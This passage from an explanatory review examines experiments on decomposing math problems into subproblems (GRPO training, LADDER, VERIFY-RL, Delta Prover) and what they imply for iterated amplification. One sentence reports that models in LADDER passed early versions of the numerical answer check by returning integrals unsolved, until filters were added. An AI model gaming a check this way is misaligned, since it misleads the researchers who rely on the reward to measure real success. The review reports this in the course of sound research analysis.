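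EleutherAI tested the version with separate calls on problems that defined functions in terms of other functions. One call worked out which values were needed, further calls found them, and another combined them. GPT-3 scored 22% on the simplest problems, against 2.8% for direct answers, but only 0.9% on problems with three levels of functions. These figures do not show that separate calls are worse than continuous text, because the tasks were different and the number of calls grew exponentially with the number of levels. The published example prompt for the combining step also contains mistakes. For example, it gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with 44, the correct value. Examples like this could lead a model to ignore the subanswers it receives, so the experiment may understate what separate calls can do.

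### Training small models on subquestions

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, has a version with a subquestion before each step of the solution. Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, used it to compare plain worked steps with steps that follow subquestions. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The plain solution starts with the calculation 2/2 = 1, and in the other version a subquestion about how many bolts of white fibre the robe needs comes before that calculation.

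The researchers trained GPT-2 models on both kinds of solution and also used two other datasets. Where a dataset had only final answers, GPT-3 wrote the solutions. The researchers discarded any worked steps whose final answer didn't match the answer key. IDA could not do this on problems without a key. GPT-3's steps were no improvement where human solutions already existed.

Shridhar and colleagues found that worked steps helped the small models and that subquestions could help further. They report an improvement of over 70% compared with the baselines, but this figure covers their training methods as a group and does not measure what the subquestions added. In one arrangement, a single model wrote both the subquestions and the answers. In another, which looks much more like IDA, one model wrote the subquestions and a second answered them, but the answering model saw the whole problem and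 all the earlier subquestions and answers. The experiment therefore tests whether stating the next goal before each step helps, but not whether hiding everything else from the answering model does.

### Turning solutions into simpler problems

A more recent experiment uses subproblems that stand on their own, but only as practice material. Zhao, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve Complex Problems via Dataset Decomposition*, start from problems with written solutions and use a stronger model, GPT-4o, as a teacher for a smaller one:

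1. The teacher divides a solution into steps and labels each with the mathematical concept it uses.
2. It writes a new question based on each step, and solves it with the original problem in view.
3. It solves the new question again without the original problem. If the two answers disagree, it generates the question afresh.
4. It divides the solutions to the new questions in the same way, down to a set depth.

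One problem is to write (3⁴ + 3²)/(3³ − 3) as a simplified fraction. The new questions include finding 3³, finding the greatest common divisor of 30 and 8, and simplifying (3³ + 3)/(3² − 1), which is the original fraction after cancelling a factor of 3. The third step in the list is possible because a self-contained question can be solved without its context, but this step will miss any mistake that the teacher makes both times.

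Zhao and colleagues then give each question a difficulty score. The score is a weighted sum of the number of parts the question splits into and the depth of its concept in a graph that links basic concepts to those built on them. The student trains on the easiest questions first. In the main mathematics experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on material from MATH. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition, and was tested on the 2025 AIME.

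| Training material | MATH, 500 test problems | AIME 2025, 30 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Original problems and solutions | 48.4% | 3.3% |
| Original problems, solutions by the teacher | 49.6% | 6.7% |
| Decomposed problems in random order | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Decomposed problems, easiest first | 51.6% | 16.7% |

Training on the decomposed material gave the best scores on both tests, but the evidence is weak. On MATH, the lead over ordinary training on the original solutions is 3.2 percentage points, or 16 problems, and each score has a margin of 2.2 points either way. On AIME, the best score is equivalent to solving five problems out of 30, compared with one for ordinary training. Training on only 30 original problems made the student worse than it was at the start, so the lead over ordinary training overstates the benefit of the decomposed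 material. On a programming test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.7% with the method and 35.4% with ordinary training, so the benefit may extend beyond mathematics.

The student's starting score on MATH shows how much small models had improved since 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Zhao and colleagues' student was about the same size as the GPT-2 model that scored 6.9%, but it scored above 40% before their training began.

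The results concern what subproblems add to worked steps. They do not directly address whether decomposition beats training on answers alone, because ordinary training in this experiment already included worked solutions. Part of the gain may come from the amount of new text by GPT-4o, which turned 360 MATH problems into 4,500 examples. Training on the teacher's solutions to the original problems controls for the quality of its writing, but not for the number of examples. The student never has to decompose a problem itself, since it gets its subproblems from the teacher and answers each test question in a single response.

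Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model could eventually teach another of similar ability if it can split problems cleanly. That would bring the method closer to IDA, but the subanswers would have to be much more reliable. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student solved about 72% of the easiest fifth of the AIME subproblems and 27% of the hardest fifth. If it had supplied its own training answers without a check to remove errors, more than a quarter would have been wrong even on the easiest subproblems.

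## Experiments that reward correct answers

The usual way to train a language model on mathematics is now reinforcement learning with an answer check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to demonstrate how to solve or split the problem, because the model writes its own steps and training favours the kinds that tend to lead to a correct answer.

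A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's text according to its score.

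IDA has no answer check, so a mistake like the sign error in the derivative example goes into the training data. With an answer check, an attempt that ends in a wrong answer gets no reward. This prevents the kind of accumulating error that ended Zhang and Parkes's self-training on long sums. But the check doesn't examine the steps, so a solution with two sign errors that cancel gets the full reward.

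Mathematics suits this method because many problems have a single short answer that a program can compare with a key. Sometimes no key is needed, because a program can test an answer numerically or run a proof through a proof checker. These experiments can show what decomposition adds when answers can be checked this way, but not whether a model would learn as well on the tasks IDA is meant for, where no such check is available.

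### Why hard problems still cause trouble

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, because every attempt has the same score. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 99.2% for a problem the model solves half the time, but only 7.7% for one it solves 1% of the time, so more than nine in ten groups on the harder problem provide no signal. An attempt that fails at the last step also gets the same score as one that fails at the first.

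Easier problems are a natural remedy, since the model will solve some of them and the check can reward it. They only have to be easy enough for the model to solve sometimes, because the check already supplies the training signal. In IDA, decomposition has a different role, because the model trains on answers produced from the answers to subproblems.

### Trees of easier integrals

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) had a model write its own easier problems for indefinite integration, the task of finding a function whose derivative is the given one. For each training problem, the model received a few suggested changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator, and wrote easier variants. It then wrote variants of those variants, up to three levels deep, and was trained on the whole collection with GRPO.

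The check needed no answer key. A program picked five random points between −10 and 10 and took an interval of length 0.1 around each. It integrated the original function numerically over each interval and compared the result with the change in the model's answer, allowing a difference of 1%. For the integral of 2x, the correct answer x² changes by 0.6 between 2.95 and 3.05, which matches the numerical result. The wrong answer x² + x changes by 0.7 and fails. Models could pass early versions of the check by returning the integral unsolved, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

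The main experiment used Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and 110 integrals that the larger GPT-4o could solve but Llama could not. The training set consisted of ten of these integrals and about 500 variants of each, and the other 100 integrals formed the test. Only five of the 5,000 variants also appeared in the test. Before this training, Llama solved 1% of the test problems, or 2% with ten attempts at each. After training on the variants, it solved 82%.

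Reinforcement learning on the ten original problems alone never scored above 3%, and its score fell to zero within 30 training steps. Simonds and Yoshiyama conclude that the gradual rise in difficulty explains the difference. This is plausible, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. But the two models also practised on different numbers of problems, ten for one and about 5,000 for the other. Training on 5,000 integrals as hard as the originals would have separated the effect of easier problems from that of more problems.

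Although the paper describes its method as recursive decomposition, the variants are not subproblems in the sense that IDA requires. One published chain runs as follows:

1. The original problem is to integrate (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1).
2. The first variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1).
3. The second is 1/(x² + 1).
4. The third is 1/x².

The variants form a curriculum, a set of practice problems of varying difficulty. The model never combines their answers, so there is no amplified answer to distil. For example, the integral of 1/x² is −1/x, which plays no part in the answer to the original problem.

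The chain also shows that variants meant to be easier may not be. The denominator of the original is (x² + 1)², so the original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which is the second variant. The first variant is considerably harder than both. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than the problems they came from, and that about 8% were effectively unsolvable. The check makes this tolerable, because a problem that the model never solves wastes computation but doesn't teach the model anything false. In IDA, however, a bad subproblem could put a wrong answer into the training data.

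A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well. The researchers tested it on the 20-question qualifying paper of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. They generated 9,000 variants of questions from the 2010 to 2024 papers, this time only two levels deep because variants at a third level were too trivial. The model's score rose from 50% to 73%, about the usual qualifying mark. The researchers did not report training on the old papers without variants, so this experiment doesn't show how much the variants contributed.

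They then raised the score to 90% by training during the test. They generated about 800 variants of each question the model had got wrong, trained on them for up to 100 steps, and counted the question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point. This added three or four questions. It did better than giving the model 100 attempts at each question without further training, so the gain did not come only from repeated attempts. However, they used the numerical check to decide when a question was solved, and contestants have no such check. Simonds and Yoshiyama therefore caution against a direct comparison with OpenAI's o1, which scored 80% without a checker.

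### What makes a subproblem valid

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, avoid bad subproblems by using the rules of calculus to generate them. To differentiate sin(x²), for example, one must first differentiate x². The answer to that subproblem, 2x, is a factor of the full answer, 2x·cos(x²). They set three conditions for a valid subproblem:

- It must be simpler than the original, measured by how deeply its functions are nested. For sums, it may be equally complex.
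- Its answer must appear in the answer to the original as a factor or a term.
- A rule of calculus must connect the two.

A language model wrote subproblems in the style of LADDER, and 21.6% of them failed at least one condition. Of all the subproblems, 5.8% were no simpler than the original problem, 11.3% had answers that didn't help solve it, and 8.7% had no rule connecting them to it. Some failed more than one condition. LADDER never aimed for subproblems whose answers help solve the original, but IDA needs them, so the failure rate is more a warning for IDA than a criticism of LADDER.

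Qasim and colleagues trained four small models on 847 problems derived from 50 hard ones, starting with the easiest. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 57.0% to 79.6% on 100 new derived problems. It reached only 60.2% when the subproblems were simpler but unrelated to the original problems, and 70.2% when valid subproblems were in random order. Both the content and the order of the subproblems therefore seem to matter.

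The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper lists 57.0% for training without decomposition, the same as for the untrained model, so there is no clear comparison with plain reinforcement learning, which trains on the original problems and rewards only the final answer. The scores by difficulty are also puzzling. Each level had 20 test problems, so scores should be multiples of 5%, yet the hardest level went from 32% to 68%. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any. The estimate that invalid subproblems would lower the score by 4.8 points comes from multiplying the failure rate by the total gain, not from training a model on them.

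No one had to supply correct answers, because a symbolic mathematics program could check every derivative. But such a program can also solve all of these problems by itself. Evans and colleagues had noted the same limitation in demonstrations produced by an algorithm.

### Subproblems taken from solutions

Two other studies from 2026 cover a wider range of mathematics, but they require more information about each problem in advance. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a full written solution. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns the solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. The model in training sees all four questions and answers them in order in one continuous text. A program checks the answers, and the model gets credit for each correct answer before its first mistake.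 If the first, second and fourth answers are correct, it gets credit for only the first two.

GRPO then compares the attempts one question at a time and adjusts only the text that answers that question. The model can therefore learn from the correct start of a solution that later fails. Half of the attempts use the four questions and half use the original problem alone, because the model will get no subproblems in the test.

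*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses subproblems only for problems the model usually gets wrong. The model first tries each problem eight times. If fewer than half the attempts succeed, it tries again with a chain of subquestions followed by the original question. Half of the reward depends on how many subquestions it gets right before its first mistake. The other half is for the final answer, but only if all the earlier answers are correct. The language model that writes the subquestions receives the correct final answer but not a worked solution, and the model in training doesn't see the answers to the subquestions. A second stage of training returns to the original problems and rewards correct solutions for being clear and concise.

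| Study | Model | Test | Plain reinforcement learning | With easier problems or subproblems | Source of the easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simonds and Yoshiyama | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 100 integrals | 3% at best | 82% | The problem alone |
| Qasim and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.5 billion | 100 derivatives | No clear comparison | 79.6% | Rules of calculus |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Seven mathematics tests | 30.9% | 35.0% | A full correct solution |
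| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | Seven mathematics tests | 36.4% | 38.3% | A full correct solution |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | Four mathematics and science tests | 55.8% | 65.9%, or 66.4% after the second stage | The correct final answer |

The last three rows give the best evidence that subproblems help beyond an answer check, because the comparison models were trained with GRPO on the original problems. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the comparison model also had as much training as both stages combined. The gain also appeared with a second set of training problems, where the first stage raised the average from 53.6% to 62.4%.

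Jiang and colleagues also tested whether their 4-billion-parameter model had improved only because it saw more questions. Its average score on five of the tests was 40.3% after plain reinforcement learning on 1,024 hard problems and 41.2% after the same training on 4,096. Training on the sets of four questions gave 41.7% when each question was a separate problem and 44.2% when the four were kept together. Seeing more questions therefore explains only part of the gain. The model did better when it could use one answer to reach the next, which it could not do when the questions were separate.

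It is less clear whether the subproblems need their own rewards. Jiang and colleagues got 43.9% when they showed the model all four questions but rewarded only the last answer, so nearly all of the improvement remained. When Liu and colleagues made a similar change, their model scored 57.6%, much closer to plain reinforcement learning than to the 65.9% it reached with rewards for subproblems. It scored 60.2% when they rewarded each correct answer to a subproblem regardless of earlier mistakes. The two studies used different models and training problems. Jiang and colleagues also had the model practise every problem in its original form throughout, which may have made the extra rewards less important.

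Part of the benefit is a better chance of solving, on the first attempt, problems that plain reinforcement learning can also solve with more attempts. With one attempt at each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Liu and colleagues' model solved 66.7% after the first stage, against 60.0% with plain reinforcement learning. With 128 attempts at each, both solved 90%. On each half of the 2025 AIME, the first-stage model still led after 128 attempts, but only by 14 problems to 13.

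Neither method teaches a model to decompose problems as IDA requires. Another model writes the subproblems by working backwards from a known solution or answer, and the trained model gets only the original question in the test. It may learn to find useful intermediate results in its worked steps, but it never has to write a self-contained subproblem for a separate call. In IDA, the model has to split a problem before anyone has solved it, which is harder.

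### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof allows a check on the decomposition as well as on the answers. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*, built a system called Delta Prover around Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, and Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system first attempts a direct proof and uses Lean's error messages to repair it. If that fails, it proceeds as follows:

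1. The model writes a plan in ordinary language and turns it into a formal outline with gaps.
2. The system extracts each gap as a separate statement to prove.
3. The model tries to prove each statement, again repairing its attempts with Lean's error messages.
4. If it can't prove some of them, it revises the outline and tries again.
5. Once every statement has a proof, the system assembles them into a proof of the original theorem.

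If the proved statements are not enough to prove the theorem, Lean will reject the assembled proof. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem accurately states a problem originally written in words.

Delta Prover proved 95.9% of the 244 problems in miniF2F, a test of competition and school-level problems. With the same maximum number of calls per problem, the same model proved 49.1% through independent attempts without repair or decomposition. That difference combines the effects of repair and decomposition. Zhou and colleagues report the effect of decomposition alone on one problem, the first from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. Repair without decomposition failed after 1,024 calls. With decomposition, the system split the proof into 83 statements and proved them in about 332 calls. A single problem can't show how often decomposition saves this much work.

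In the terms of the 2019 proposal, this is amplification without distillation. The model's weights never change, so solving one problem doesn't reduce the computation needed for the next. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding reinforcement learning in future work. A model trained on the assembled proofs would come close to IDA, except that Lean would keep false proofs out of the training data.

### School and competition mathematics in 2026

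In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, according to an AFP report in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). These were the first perfect scores by AI. A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 out of 42 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

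Much smaller models also do well on the MATH competition problems. Liu and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3.5 on 134 of these problems. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 95.5% and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 88.7%.

Researchers can therefore no longer learn much about IDA from a high score on school mathematics. If a model already solves nearly every problem by writing out its steps, a better training method can barely improve its score. A strong model's earlier training also includes so much mathematics that researchers could not easily tell whether it learned how to split a problem from their demonstrations or already knew how.

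Small models still get enough problems wrong to make a comparison possible. In the same tests, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters solved 45.9% of the MATH problems and the one with 0.8 billion solved 18.1%, partly because many of the smaller model's answers ran past the length limit and counted as wrong. Researchers can also restrict the number of correct answers available in training, which directly tests the 2019 project's second goal, and they can withhold the answer check until the final test. If they trained one copy of a small model with the check and another only on its own combined answers, the difference in scores would measure how much IDA loses without the check.
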